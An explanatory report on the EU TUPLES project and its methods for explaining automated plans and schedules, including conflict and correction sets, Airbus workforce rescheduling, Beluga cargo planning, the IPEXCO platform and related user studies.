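# Explaining automated plans and schedules in the TUPLES project

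## The project and its basic forms of explanation

TUPLES (Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations) was a research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded it, and its budget was about €3.8 million. Pozzi (2024), in *From OR to Trustworthy AI*, counts five universities and three companies as partners. The companies supplied the problems. Airbus's were managing the logistics of the aircraft parts that its Beluga cargo planes carry, assigning work teams to manufacturing tasks, and choosing an airport when an emergency forces a flight to divert. Optit, the Bologna software firm where Pozzi works, supplied the problems of running energy plants and routing waste-collection trucks. SciSports, a football data company, supplied the problem of deciding which players a club should buy and sell.

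Industry had been slow to adopt planning software. *Building trustworthy AI for planning and scheduling*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, attributes this to a lack of confidence in the available methods. The final report, also on CORDIS, lists three scientific objectives: to combine machine learning with explicit reasoning, to verify and test the results, and to explain them. The report rates most of the technologies at level 4 (validated in a laboratory) on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and some demonstrators at levels 5 to 7.

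### Plans, schedules and scores

In AI, planning means choosing actions and their order to reach a goal. A parent who has to shop, cook dinner and drive the children to a match in one afternoon has a planning problem. In scheduling, the tasks are mostly known beforehand, and each one must be given a time and the people or machines it needs, as in a school timetable. A constraint is a condition that the plan or schedule must meet, for instance that no teacher has two classes in the same hour. A solver is software that searches for a plan or schedule; a navigation app contains one that searches for routes. A set of goals or constraints is infeasible when no plan or schedule can satisfy all of them together.

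A policy is a rule that picks the next action in every state, without setting out the whole course in advance. A thermostat, for example, follows a simple policy of heating below a set temperature and stopping above it. TUPLES also dealt with policies learned by neural networks, which need a different kind of explanation.

A solver normally looks for a solution with a good score, but telling an operator (the person who makes or approves the plan) that nothing else scored higher is of little use when they question the result. Optit's waste-collection problem is an example. According to Pozzi, there are several thousand bins to empty, each truck has a maximum load and each shift a maximum length. Routes are scored on six criteria: the number of trucks and shifts, total distance, total duration, how compact the trips are, how much their areas overlap, and how fairly the hours are divided between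 them. If the operator asks why a bin belongs to one trip when the truck on another trip drives right past it, "these routes scored best" is the same answer they would get for any other bin. The operator still wouldn't know whether moving the bin would add two minutes, overload the truck or push a driver past the end of the shift.

The score also depends on weights. Somebody had to decide how many extra kilometres a fairer division of hours is worth, and the operator may disagree with that decision. Citing the score does not answer this objection, because the score is calculated using the disputed weights. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, assume that users' preferences are hard to draw out and do not fit into a single utility function. The solution also may not have the best possible score, because on large problems a solver commonly returns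 one valid plan, perhaps a good one, when its time runs out.

The operator's question about the bin has the form "why this rather than that?" A contrastive explanation answers such a question by comparing the solution with the alternative the person had in mind. Most questions about plans seem to have this form. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants plans from three different settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 89.9% were contrastive and concerned a specific decision in the plan. Participants most often asked why the plan included a particular action (75 questions).

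### Solving again with the alternative added

Krarup and colleagues, whose work predates TUPLES, answer such a question by turning the person's alternative into a constraint and running the solver again. In their running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to put two pallets on the right shelves. In the original plan, which takes 20 minutes, Jerry carries both pallets while Tom prepares the shelves. Tom visits the second pallet's shelf early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't pick it up then.

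To answer, the program attaches a new fact to the loading action, one that becomes true only when Tom has loaded that pallet, and adds this fact to the goals, so every plan for the altered problem must contain the action. The solver needs no change. A separate checker validates the new plan against the original model, and the person sees the two plans side by side, with colours marking actions that were added, removed or moved to another time. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes, so letting Tom carry the pallet adds three and a half minutes.

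The method applies the question literally, which can produce odd answers. For the question of why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the new plan has Tom prepare it to no purpose and then carry on much as before, for a total of 23 minutes. Krarup and colleagues built a stricter version in which the added action must contribute to a goal, which raises the total to 29 minutes. The fair comparison depends on what the person meant by the question.

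Tests of computing speed were encouraging. They used 840 altered problems generated from random questions, and the median extra wait was under four seconds on each of the twelve underlying problems. In 86 cases the solver found no plan within the time limit. On the harder problems, the added constraint often led to a better plan than the original because it steered the search away from an unpromising region. Asking "why not?" can therefore expose a weakness in the original plan as well as justify it.

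There is less evidence from people. Twenty volunteers, including students, engineers and software developers, imagined that they worked in the warehouse and questioned the plan. Half of them saw the two plans with the differences highlighted, and half saw the plans without highlighting. The median response to statements that the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree" with highlighting and "neutral" without it. This result concerns lay people's satisfaction with a display and does not show whether they made better decisions.

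TUPLES applied this kind of question to waste collection. Pozzi, speaking a year before the project ended, said the aim was to explain why a given bin belongs to one trip instead of another. According to CORDIS, the finished demonstrator plans routes for a whole city in two stages. It also offers contrastive explanations, a simulation of how well the routes hold up under disruption, and interactive "destroy and repair" exploration. In routing, "destroy and repair" usually means removing some stops from the current routes and reinserting them differently, leaving the rest in place. Czech Technical University's *When AI knows where to put the trash* adds that the system accounts for street closures, limits on noise at night and places that need service at a precise time, and that it proposes new routes when a truck breaks down.

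CORDIS does not describe what an explanation looks like on the operator's screen. If it follows the warehouse pattern, the operator moves the bin to the other trip, the solver repairs the routes around that choice, and the operator can compare the distances, durations and overlaps of the two sets of routes. Neither Pozzi nor CORDIS reports testing these explanations with the people who plan the rounds.

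### Naming what the alternative costs

Solving again has two weaknesses. If no plan contains the person's alternative, there is nothing to compare, and Krarup and colleagues explicitly don't address how to explain such cases. If there is a new plan, it doesn't show which of its differences are unavoidable. For example, it may drop a delivery because every plan with that alternative must drop it, or because the solver happened to drop that one.

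Eifler and Hoffmann answer the question "why not *p*?" by stating what the person would have to give up in any plan with property *p*. In their example, two trucks with three units of fuel each deliver packages around a small town, and the person may care about eleven properties of the plan. If someone asks why the red truck does not avoid the road between the café and the packing station, the answer is that a single truck could then no longer deliver both package 0 and package 2. Conversely, if someone asks why a single truck does not deliver both packages, the answer is that the red truck would then have to use that road.

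*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions that such answers rely on. Let *G* be the set of goals under discussion.

- A **conflict** is a set *C* ⊆ *G* such that no plan achieves all of *C*, although for every proper subset of *C* some plan achieves all of that subset. The technical name is a minimal unsolvable subset, or MUS.
- A **correction** is a set *R* ⊆ *G* such that some plan achieves everything in *G* except *R*, although no plan achieves everything in *G* except *R*′ for any proper subset *R*′ of *R*. This is a minimal correction set, or MCS.

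For the parent with the busy afternoon, cooking dinner and going to the match both take up the evening, so {dinner, match} is a conflict. The corrections are {dinner} and {match}. Shopping is compatible with both activities, so it appears in no conflict or correction. The same definitions apply to constraints on a schedule, as in the Airbus work-team scheduler, and to goals of a plan, as in the Beluga cargo tool and the interactive planning platform IPEXCO.

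One way to find a conflict, based on its definition, is to start from an infeasible set, remove one member at a time, and test whether the rest is feasible. If the rest is still infeasible, the member stays out because the conflict does not depend on it; otherwise it goes back in. For example, four goals A, B, C and D might have the conflicts {A,B} and {B,C,D}, which are unknown when the search starts.

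| Goal taken out | Goals left to test | Feasible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | no | A stays out |
| B | C, D | yes | B goes back |
| C | B, D | yes | C goes back |
| D | B, C | yes | D goes back |

The procedure tests each goal once and ends with {B,C,D}. One pass is enough because removing a goal never makes the others harder to achieve, so a goal that was necessary for the clash at one step stays necessary as the set shrinks. The result depends on the order of the tests, and starting with D and working backwards gives {A,B} instead.

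Each test is a full run of the solver, and a "no" requires proof that no plan exists, which is the hard part in many planning problems. Running out of time does not count as proof. Listing every conflict is even harder, because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, and so can the number of corrections.

Once all the conflicts are known, the corrections can be computed without any more planning. A hitting set contains at least one goal from each conflict, and it is minimal if removing any goal from it would leave some conflict without one. The corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets. This is because every infeasible set of goals contains a conflict (the removal procedure would find one), so a set becomes feasible exactly when at least one goal is removed from each of its conflicts.

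In the example, B belongs to both conflicts, so {B} is a correction. Keeping B means giving up A to break {A,B} and either C or D to break {B,C,D}, which gives the corrections {A,C} and {A,D}. There are no others, since {A,B} also hits both conflicts but doesn't need A.

Now suppose the current plan achieves A, C and D, and the operator asks "why not B?" Fouilhé and colleagues compute the answer from the conflicts that B would complete. Writing *T* for the goals that the plan already achieves, the answer is the collection

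{ *K* ∖ {B} : *K* is a conflict and *K* ⊆ *T* ∪ {B} },

from which they keep only the sets that contain no smaller set of the collection. Here it consists of {A} and {C,D}. In words, B clashes with A, and it also clashes with C and D together.

An operator told only about the first clash would give up A, ask for B again and find that it still did not fit. To find everything that must be given up for B, the tool looks at the corrections that leave B in place, {A,C} and {A,D}. Keeping B therefore means giving up A and either C or D. Solving again with B as a requirement might have returned a plan with B and C, but the operator would not have learned that B and D was also possible, or that A had to go in either case. The answer uses no scores, and the operator chooses between C and D.

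All of this holds only for the formal model. Two collection rounds may conflict in the model because of an eight-hour shift limit, even though the operator knows a driver who would gladly work half an hour longer. Conversely, a correction may restore feasibility in the model but rely on a street that is closed for the market. Krarup and colleagues note that users may have preferences that nobody modelled, and that a user may reasonably decide that the model is deficient and keep their own plan.

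The choice of *G* also limits the explanations, because a conflict can contain only items in *G*. In the delivery example, the goals clash because the trucks run short of fuel, but the fuel limit belongs to the fixed part of the problem and never appears in an answer. The person learns that avoiding the road rules out using one truck for the two packages, but they would have to work out for themselves that a fourth unit of fuel might resolve the conflict.

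## Explaining and repairing disrupted work schedules at Airbus

While TUPLES was developing its tools for Airbus, researchers from the University of Bologna and Airbus asked aerospace staff what they wanted from scheduling software. Between October 2023 and January 2024, 15 people in senior roles at a large European manufacturer sorted 15 cards that each named a feature, such as a user guide or a chart. They grouped the features by whether they make a system's decisions easier to understand, make no difference or get in the way, and then ranked the cards within each group.

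Twelve participants thought that error messages with guidance would help, and the same number chose help texts and consistent results. Ten considered technical jargon a hindrance. Transparency of the algorithms ranked first, but eight people had sorted that card under "no difference", so its rank reflects the views of at most seven people. Participants judged the names of features without trying a working tool, and no card described a conflict, a correction or an alternative schedule. The card for error messages came closest. Its popularity gives some support to telling operators what went wrong and what they can do about it, but doesn't show that this would help them schedule better.

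*Human factors and emerging needs in aerospace manufacturing planning and scheduling* (Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews, held in the same months, with 15 people involved in this work about their roles and difficulties. Much of the work they described was rearranging plans. Team leaders reallocate people every day and have to allow for illness and missing qualifications, while customers' requests pile up towards the end of the day. A crane may be in the wrong place, or two hangars may expect the same aircraft section because nobody passed on where it was. Tall parts such as the vertical tail plane cannot travel outdoors in strong wind. The interviewees also had firm priorities. If a job for the final assembly line and another outstanding job are both due at six o'clock, the assembly line always comes first. The interviews cover a single company and record how people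 describe their work, so they are better evidence of which problems occur than of which software would solve them.

### The task and its disruptions

*Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem* (Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues, 2025) describes a work-team scheduler for an aircraft manufacturing site where teams move parts between buildings and load and unload cargo. The data cover three months of eight-hour shifts, averaging 67.6 jobs each. Operators currently assign the jobs by hand. Each job's duration includes the return to base, so the solver does not have to work out routes.

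In the basic version of the problem, start times are fixed and the solver only chooses teams. Let *x*(*t*,*w*) be 1 if team *w* does job *t*, and 0 otherwise. The constraints are:

- Every job goes to exactly one team, so for each *t* the values *x*(*t*,*w*) add up to 1 over all teams.
- A team takes only jobs that fit its qualifications and working hours.
- Certain jobs, such as two that move the same part, go to the same team.
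- No team does two jobs at once. For each team *w* and each job *t*, the values *x*(*t*′,*w*) of all jobs *t*′ in progress when *t* starts add up to at most 1.

The solver looks for a schedule that uses few teams and divides the work fairly, with a small gap between the busiest and the least busy team. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the smallest number of teams in under a second on every shift. Dividing the work fairly was harder, because although Gurobi brought the gap down to about 15 minutes on average within ten seconds, it could not prove for two thirds of the shifts or more that no fairer schedule existed.

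A broken-down truck, a fire drill that empties a hangar, or wind that closes part of the site can disrupt the schedule. Jobs last between 15 and 60 minutes, so the operators have little time to react. According to Bleukx and colleagues, they often postpone the affected jobs to the next planning period. Reassigning the jobs is difficult because the teams with the right qualifications are usually busy.

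### What the operator sees

When the remaining teams cannot cover all the jobs, the tool can compute a conflict, which shows why, or a correction, which shows which requirements to drop. Both depend on which constraints the tool treats as fixed and leaves out of what it presents to the operator. For Bleukx and colleagues, a conflict can contain the requirements that each job gets a team, that certain jobs share a team and that no team does two jobs at once. Qualifications, working hours and the disruption itself are fixed. A correction can only drop jobs or separate jobs that should share a team. The ban on doing two jobs at once is also fixed here, since an operator can't resolve a clash by sending one team to two places.

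Suppose three jobs run from 10:00 to 10:30 and three teams can do them, but the third team's truck is unavailable until 10:30. The conflict consists of the three jobs and the rule that neither remaining team can do two of them at once. Dropping any one job is a correction. A correction cannot extend a shift that ends at 10:25 by five minutes, because working hours are fixed.

The prototype described by Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024) displays the schedule as a chart with one row per team and one bar per job, and operators can override the solver's assignments. When no complete schedule is possible, there would normally be nothing to draw, so the program assigns as many jobs as it can and places the rest in an extra row called "Unset". It highlights the jobs in the conflict and lists the constraints in words.

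From there the operator has three ways to proceed. First, they can resolve conflicts one at a time, giving up one constraint from each until a schedule exists. This is easy to follow but can give up more constraints than necessary. In the earlier example with the conflicts {A,B} and {B,C,D}, the operator might give up A to resolve the first conflict and B to resolve the second, although giving up B alone would have resolved both. Second, they can start from a correction, which resolves all conflicts together. If they accept only part of it, the program computes a new one for what remains. Third, they can give each job a weight and have the solver keep the set of jobs with the highest total weight. This would let operators express the rule from the interviews that final assembly comes first.

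### Tests on generated disruptions

Bleukx and colleagues tested the explanations on 4,663 disruptions from a generator whose settings they had worked out with the site's operators. The results cover only computing time and the size of the explanations.

Finding the smallest possible conflict took 2.06 seconds on average and timed out in 5.81% of cases, while finding an arbitrary conflict took 1.13 seconds and timed out in 0.04%. The smallest conflicts contained 4.42 constraints on average, compared with 4.55 for the arbitrary ones. The extra second hardly matters to someone rearranging half-hour jobs, but the timeouts do. When two teams were missing for the whole shift, the search for the smallest conflict failed in about 30% of cases. Slightly smaller conflicts do not justify that risk, and Bleukx and colleagues also favour the simpler search for an arbitrary conflict.

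The method that finds the best correction took 0.82 seconds and dropped 6.29 jobs on average, while the method that accepts any correction took 0.88 seconds and dropped 7.31. Neither method timed out.

The sizes varied widely with the type of disruption. These averages combine both methods of each kind:

| Disruption | Constraints in the conflict | Constraints in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All teams unavailable at once | 1.00 | 12.31 |
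| Five to ten separate disruptions | 2.16 | 13.18 |
| Half the teams or more unavailable at once | 2.89 | 8.55 |
| Random delays | 3.05 | 7.67 |
| One to three short disruptions | 6.23 | 4.75 |
| Two teams missing for the whole shift | 8.05 | 6.90 |
| One team unavailable for hours at a time | 9.12 | 1.87 |
| One team missing for the whole shift | 9.49 | 2.63 |

Short conflicts mostly go with large corrections. If all teams are unavailable at ten o'clock, no job can be done at that hour, so each conflict contains a single job and all of those jobs must be dropped. If only one team is missing, a conflict arises only when there are more overlapping jobs than the remaining teams can cover, so it is longer, but dropping two or three jobs usually resolves everything. Short conflicts are easier to read, but an operator who sees a single one-job conflict could easily conclude that the disruption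 is small when it is at its worst. Only the correction shows how much work the site could lose.

### Repair by ranked objectives

Dropping a job is drastic if the team is only ten minutes late. Bleukx and colleagues therefore also built a repair method that can change a job's start time as well as move it to another team. The method must respect each job's earliest start and deadline, and the requirement that some jobs finish before others begin.

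The repaired schedule should stay close to the original, which can mean several things. The method uses five objectives: complete as many jobs as possible, reassign few jobs to other teams, shift few jobs in time, keep the total shift small, and keep the largest single shift small. Completing jobs always comes first, and the order of the other four varies. The solver optimises the first objective, adds the value it reached as a constraint, then does the same for each remaining objective in order. It has five seconds per objective, so a repair takes at most 25 seconds.

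In the example with three jobs at ten o'clock, the solver could move one to 10:30 if its deadline allows this and a qualified team is free. If the qualified team already has a job at 10:30, that job must also move or change teams, which may set off a chain of changes that is tedious to work out by hand.

The averages for the four orders were as follows. The shifts are presumably in minutes.

| Objective after completing jobs | Dropped | Reassigned | Shifted | Total shift | Largest shift |
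|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocation first | 1.00 | 8.37 | 23.21 | 289.21 | 24.04 |
| Shift first | 0.96 | 22.60 | 17.59 | 244.75 | 21.40 |
| Total shift first | 0.98 | 22.48 | 16.66 | 198.93 | 16.15 |
| Largest shift first | 0.98 | 22.95 | 17.54 | 199.71 | 14.91 |

"Reallocation first" keeps most jobs with their original teams but moves more of them in time. "Shift first" changes the times of between five and six fewer jobs, but the teams of about 14 more. On one schedule that Bleukx and colleagues illustrate, "reallocation first" reassigned 3 jobs and shifted 12, while "shift first" reassigned 14 and shifted 4. Which is better depends on the day. The operator may prefer to change the teams if the assembly line is waiting for parts at set times, but a later start may cause less confusion if the teams are already on their way.

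In the table, "total shift first" produced fewer shifted jobs than "shift first", although "shift first" should produce the fewest. This happened because the solver had only five seconds and the number of shifted jobs is hard to minimise. The solver proved that it had found the minimum in only 60% of cases, compared with 80% for the total shift. "Shift first" would presumably do better with more time, so the table shows what the tool can offer within five seconds.

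Correction and repair solve different problems. A correction keeps every start time fixed, while repair can use any slack before the deadlines. This slack accounts for most of the fall from 6.29 dropped jobs with correction to about one with repair. The effect is clearest for random delays, where corrections contained 7.67 constraints on average but repair dropped only one job in every hundred cases. When all teams were unavailable at once, repair still dropped 2.87 jobs on average. The generated disruptions other than delays directly affected between 11 and 12 jobs on average, which is roughly how many the site would lose if operators postponed every affected job.

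The same difference affects what a conflict means. "These three jobs cannot all be done" is true as long as nobody may move them, and an operator who then sees a repaired schedule containing all three might wonder why they were said to conflict. Bleukx and colleagues leave explanations for the version with movable start times to future work. For now, repair gives the operator up to four finished schedules to compare but does not explain why a particular job had to change. With "reallocation first", there are on average more than 30 reassignments and shifts to check.

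Ranking the objectives avoids having to decide in advance how many minutes of delay one reassignment is worth, as a weighted score would require. But under "reallocation first", the solver will shift any number of jobs to avoid a single extra reassignment. The first objective also counts all jobs equally, although the people whom Morandini and colleagues interviewed give some jobs more weight than others. The prototype's job weights would be an obvious addition to the repair method.

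### The software behind the explanations

The scheduler uses CPMpy, a Python library that lets developers write constraints once and try different solvers. Strahl and colleagues used its built-in functions for finding conflicts and corrections in the prototype. In their early tests on 60 generated schedules, a conflict took between 0.60 and 1.13 seconds to find and contained ten constraints on average, whether the schedule covered 6 hours or 24.

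Ten constraints are a lot to take in at once, so Strahl and colleagues suggest step-wise explanations, which break the reasoning into small steps. Each step derives a simple fact from a few constraints and the facts already derived. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns introduced the idea in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020) to explain logic puzzles. For the three jobs at ten o'clock, the first step might be that the third team can't take any of them, and the second that the other two teams can take only one each.

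Computing a good sequence of explanation steps used to be slow. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the proof that a solver can write when it shows that no solution exists. It removes the steps that the proof doesn't need and translates the rest back into the user's own constraints. The quickest version was about 100 times faster than the earlier method on Sudokus and job-shop problems (scheduling work on machines), but its explanations were longer, averaging 24.3 steps for a job-shop problem. A version that also simplifies each step averaged 2.2, close to the earlier method's 2.1, and was still at least ten times faster than that method. Nobody has yet reported using this approach on the Airbus schedules.

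Symmetry can also save time. Two teams with the same qualifications and hours are interchangeable, and constraints can be too. Once the removal procedure has shown that one constraint is necessary to a conflict, any constraint interchangeable with it in the remaining set must also be necessary and needs no test. Bleukx, Verhaeghe and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation* to find conflicts five to ten times faster. Their 272 test problems were highly symmetric, such as fitting pigeons into too few holes, so the gain could be much smaller on a real shift with differently qualified teams. Symmetry might also spare operators a list of conflicts that differ only in which of several interchangeable constraints they contain.

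### Plans for a user study

Strahl and colleagues planned two studies with expert users, one comparing the ways of restoring a schedule and one on how to display and describe conflicts. In 2025 Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues wrote that they were setting up a user study to test how well the explanations work in practice. No results appear to have been published since. CORDIS's *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations* lists the project's publications, including the scheduling paper, the card-sorting exercise and the interviews, but apparently no test of the scheduler with its intended users.

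*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025) shows that such tests are feasible. It covers a similar problem, in which workers with different skills and instruments travel between jobs, and reports a user study with industry experts that supported the potential usefulness of its explanations. A natural test at Airbus would compare the tool with present practice, measuring how long operators take to get from a disruption to a schedule they accept and how many jobs they postpone.

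## Trade-offs between goals in Beluga cargo planning and the IPEXCO platform

Unlike the work-team scheduler, the Beluga cargo planning tool has been tested with its intended users. Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations*.

Beluga aircraft bring wings and other large parts to the site on jigs, the frames that hold them in transit. Each loaded jig stays on a rack until the factory needs its part. The empty jig then returns to the racks and leaves on a later flight, because the plant that made the part needs it again. Jigs can only enter or leave a rack at its two ends, one facing the aircraft and the other facing the factory. If the jig that the factory wants next is behind another one, workers must first move the one in front to a different rack, which takes 30 minutes. These swaps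 become more likely as the racks fill up, and in the worst case the whole system jams, which could cost millions of euros in delay penalties.

When a new flight arrives or the production schedule changes, experienced engineers replan by hand, which can take up to two hours. The problem is hard for solvers too, even with fewer than ten jigs and five racks, so the tool plans one flight at a time, starting from the racks as the previous plan left them. An explanation of why the plan for the third flight can't keep a rack empty therefore applies only to that starting point. A different plan for the second flight might have avoided the problem.

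### Limits as goals

Operators compare plans by their length, the number of swaps and the number of racks left free. They prefer to set limits for swaps and free racks, such as "fewer than two swaps", and the tool adds these limits to the goals. It also adds maintenance that takes a rack or trailer out of use to the goals. If maintenance were a fixed part of the problem, like the fuel limit in the earlier delivery example, postponing it could not be part of an explanation.

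In one conflict in the tool, four goals can't all be met: part 12 goes to production, a certain trailer is in maintenance, there are no swaps, and one rack stays empty. With that trailer out of use and the rack kept free, part 12 can't reach production without a swap. The operator can resolve this conflict by accepting a swap, using the empty rack, postponing the maintenance or delaying the part. The best choice may depend on facts outside the model, such as whether a mechanic is already on the way.

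The conflict does not show how many swaps would be enough. To find out, the operator could add "at most one swap" and "at most two swaps" as separate goals. If one swap is enough, the operator has to give up only "no swaps"; otherwise, they have to give up "at most one swap" as well. Adding these goals makes the list longer and means more conflicts to compute.

### Finding one conflict or all of them

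The tool has two methods for finding conflicts. The first, QUICKXPLAIN, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, finds a single conflict. It works like the removal procedure described earlier but tests goals in groups. If the first five of ten goals are infeasible together, QUICKXPLAIN can discard the other five after one test instead of five.

MARCO, which Liffiton and colleagues published in 2016, lists every conflict. It keeps track of the sets of goals it has already settled and repeatedly picks one that it hasn't. If the set is infeasible, MARCO shrinks it to a conflict and from then on skips every set that contains this conflict. If the set is feasible, MARCO adds goals until no more fit. The goals left out are a correction, and MARCO can skip every subset of the goals that fit. In the earlier example with the conflicts {A,B} and {B,C,D}, five rounds can settle all 16 possible sets:

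| Set picked | Feasible? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | no | conflict {B,C,D} |
| A, B, C | no | conflict {A,B} |
| A, C, D | yes | correction {B} |
| B, C | yes | correction {A,D} |
| B, D | yes | correction {A,C} |

Twenty goals can be combined into more than a million sets. MARCO skips most of them, but it still needs one round for each conflict and each correction.

For the feasibility tests, Eifler and colleagues combine QUICKXPLAIN with SSBP, a fast solver written for the Beluga problem. SSBP makes a series of attempts of limited length. In each, it repeatedly chooses a useful next step, such as getting a jig onto a trailer, and picks at random among the actions likely to achieve it. If SSBP finds a plan, the goals are feasible, but because it is incomplete, a plan may still exist even if every attempt fails.

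This can make a reported conflict wrong, since the whole set of goals may in fact be feasible. No other error is possible, because every "feasible" result comes with a plan, which guarantees that removing any one goal from the reported set leaves a feasible set. An operator misled by such an error might delay part 12 even though some plan would have delivered it on time without a swap.

MARCO runs with Aries, a solver that turns the task into a series of constraint problems, each allowing more swaps than the last. Given enough time, a constraint solver can prove that such a problem has no solution. Eifler and colleagues give no running times for either combination, so it is unclear how long an operator would wait for a proven conflict. The platform could show QUICKXPLAIN's conflict immediately, marked as provisional, while Aries tries to confirm it. Aries would only need to test the reported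 set, because SSBP has already found plans for the rest.

### The operator test and the competition

In May 2025, engineers who plan the use of the racks tried parts of the tool at Airbus's Finkenwerder site in Hamburg. Eifler and colleagues report that the engineers appreciated getting explainable advice under time pressure, and that the tool reduced their stress while leaving them in full control of the final plan. The impressions of domain experts are valuable, but the paper does not state how many engineers took part, what tasks they were given or how their stress was measured. The engineers may also have valued the automatic plans more than the explanations, since the tool provides both. CORDIS lists no fuller report among the project's deliverables and publications, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere.

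Airbus and TUPLES also opened the problem to outside researchers in the Beluga AI Challenge. Two tracks covered solving large problems, with and without uncertainty, and a third covered explanation. A team from Linköping University won the explanation track in 2025. WASP, a Swedish research programme to which some of the team belong, reports that their system generated hypothetical scenarios to highlight the important aspects of the real problem. An LLM then put the reasoning into words for engineers with no background in AI.

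*Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (Gnad, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) adapts questions from this track for a tool called PlanPilot. The questions include why a jig goes on one rack instead of another and what would change if a rack were unavailable. PlanPilot narrows down the set of all plans up to a chosen length and can count the plans that remain. It tests whether swaps are avoidable by forbidding the actions that make up swaps, one by one, until every remaining plan contains one that is still allowed.

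Counting plans provides information that conflicts do not. Two choices may both be feasible, but if one leaves a thousand plans and the other only one, the first gives the operator more room to react to a late flight. The answers depend on the chosen plan length, however, because a longer plan may allow what a shorter one does not. Gnad and colleagues tested PlanPilot's computing performance on competition problems, but did not test it with operators.

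### Exploring plans with IPEXCO

The Beluga work also used IPEXCO, a web platform that TUPLES built for exploring plans for many kinds of problem. Eifler and Fouilhé (2025) describe in *IPEXCO* how it works. The user first lists everything they might want from a plan and chooses which goals to enforce. The solver returns a sample plan that achieves the enforced goals, and perhaps some of the others, or reports that no such plan exists. The user can ask questions about this result before choosing the goals for the next round. They can also add goals at any time, since people often notice what they want only after seeing a plan that lacks it.

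New goals have to be translated into a formal language. Users can fill in a ready-made sentence or type their own for an LLM to translate. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), which means that a child is never at the store at any point in the plan. A wrong translation could easily go unnoticed, because the solver would give a correct answer about the wrong goal. Translating the formula back into words is one safeguard. A user who types "deliver p2 before p0" would then read that p0 will not reach its destination until p2 has reached its own.

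Fouilhé and colleagues increased the number of question types the platform can answer from one to six. They collected these types in an interview with the future users of a planning tool at a manufacturing company.

| Situation | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Why is there no plan? | Conflicts among the enforced goals |
| No plan | How can I get a plan? | Corrections of the enforced goals |
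| Plan found | Why are these goals not satisfied? | Conflicts that they would complete |
| Plan found | What if I enforce them? | The same conflicts |
| Plan found | Can they be satisfied? | The same conflicts, as a yes or no |
| Plan found | How can they be satisfied? | Corrections that leave them in place |

On the parent's busy afternoon, the only conflict is {dinner, match}. Suppose the plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks "why not dinner?" Adding dinner would complete the conflict. Removing dinner from the conflict leaves {match}, so the answer is that dinner clashes with the match. If the plan includes only shopping, adding dinner completes no conflict, so the answer is an empty list and the parent can add dinner without giving anything up. If the parent then asks for dinner and the match together, removing both from the conflict leaves the empty set, which means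 the two goals can't be combined whatever else the parent gives up.

For "how" questions, these last two results have the opposite meanings. An empty list means that the request is impossible, and a list containing the empty set means that it can be met without giving up any other goal. Mistaking one type of question for another could therefore reverse the answer. "Can" questions can also mislead, because they assume that the user wants to keep everything in the current plan. If the plan includes the match, the answer to "can I cook dinner?" is no, although dinner is possible without the match.

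In the chat version, four LLM agents handle the language. One suggests questions, one identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns, one translates new goals, and one puts the result into everyday words. A conventional solver computes the conflicts and corrections. Before using these results to answer a question, the chat shows the user how it interpreted the question.

The LLM can answer follow-up questions without calling the solver. In a sample conversation from Eifler and Fouilhé, the user sees three conflicts and asks whether any goal appears in all of them. The LLM correctly names the delivery of grandma's groceries and confirms that dropping it would make a plan possible. This follows from the rule that a correction must include a goal from every conflict. But the LLM takes the answer from information it already has, and no formal method checks what it writes.

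### Studies with lay people

Before TUPLES began, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested whether explanations based on conflicts help users. For each of three planning problems they had 100 lay participants, half of whom could ask questions and get explanations. Participants chose which goals to enforce and had up to 30 minutes to score as many points as possible. When planning a parents' afternoon, those with explanations did better throughout. On a delivery problem they did significantly better from about 15 minutes onwards, and on planning for a Mars rover there was no significant difference overall. Participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on all three problems, so a high rating does not imply a higher score. The results may slightly overstate the benefit of explanations, because the researchers excluded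 people who had access to them but asked nothing.

Fouilhé and colleagues then compared two ways of presenting such explanations. Of 131 lay participants, 66 used the LLM chat and 65 chose from fixed questions with template answers. They had 15 minutes to work on a parents' afternoon with 19 goals, each worth one to three points. The researchers computed the goals' 224 conflicts and 313 corrections in advance so that participants would not have to wait. Participants could not see the sample plans, only lists of achieved goals and the explanations. The best solution, worth 27 points, gives up drinks with friends, one of the most valuable goals, so anyone who started with the most valuable goals and never revised them would miss it.

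| | LLM chat | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the best score | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time (minutes) | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so either version could have a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely. Chat users nevertheless rated the help significantly higher. They asked half as many questions, but one chat question can cover many goals. For example, "Can I enforce any other goals?" triggers a separate query for each goal not yet enforced. If each query is counted separately, chat users made 41.7 on average.

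In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.328), while the other group showed no such link. The correlation accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores and does not show that asking questions raised them. More motivated participants may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

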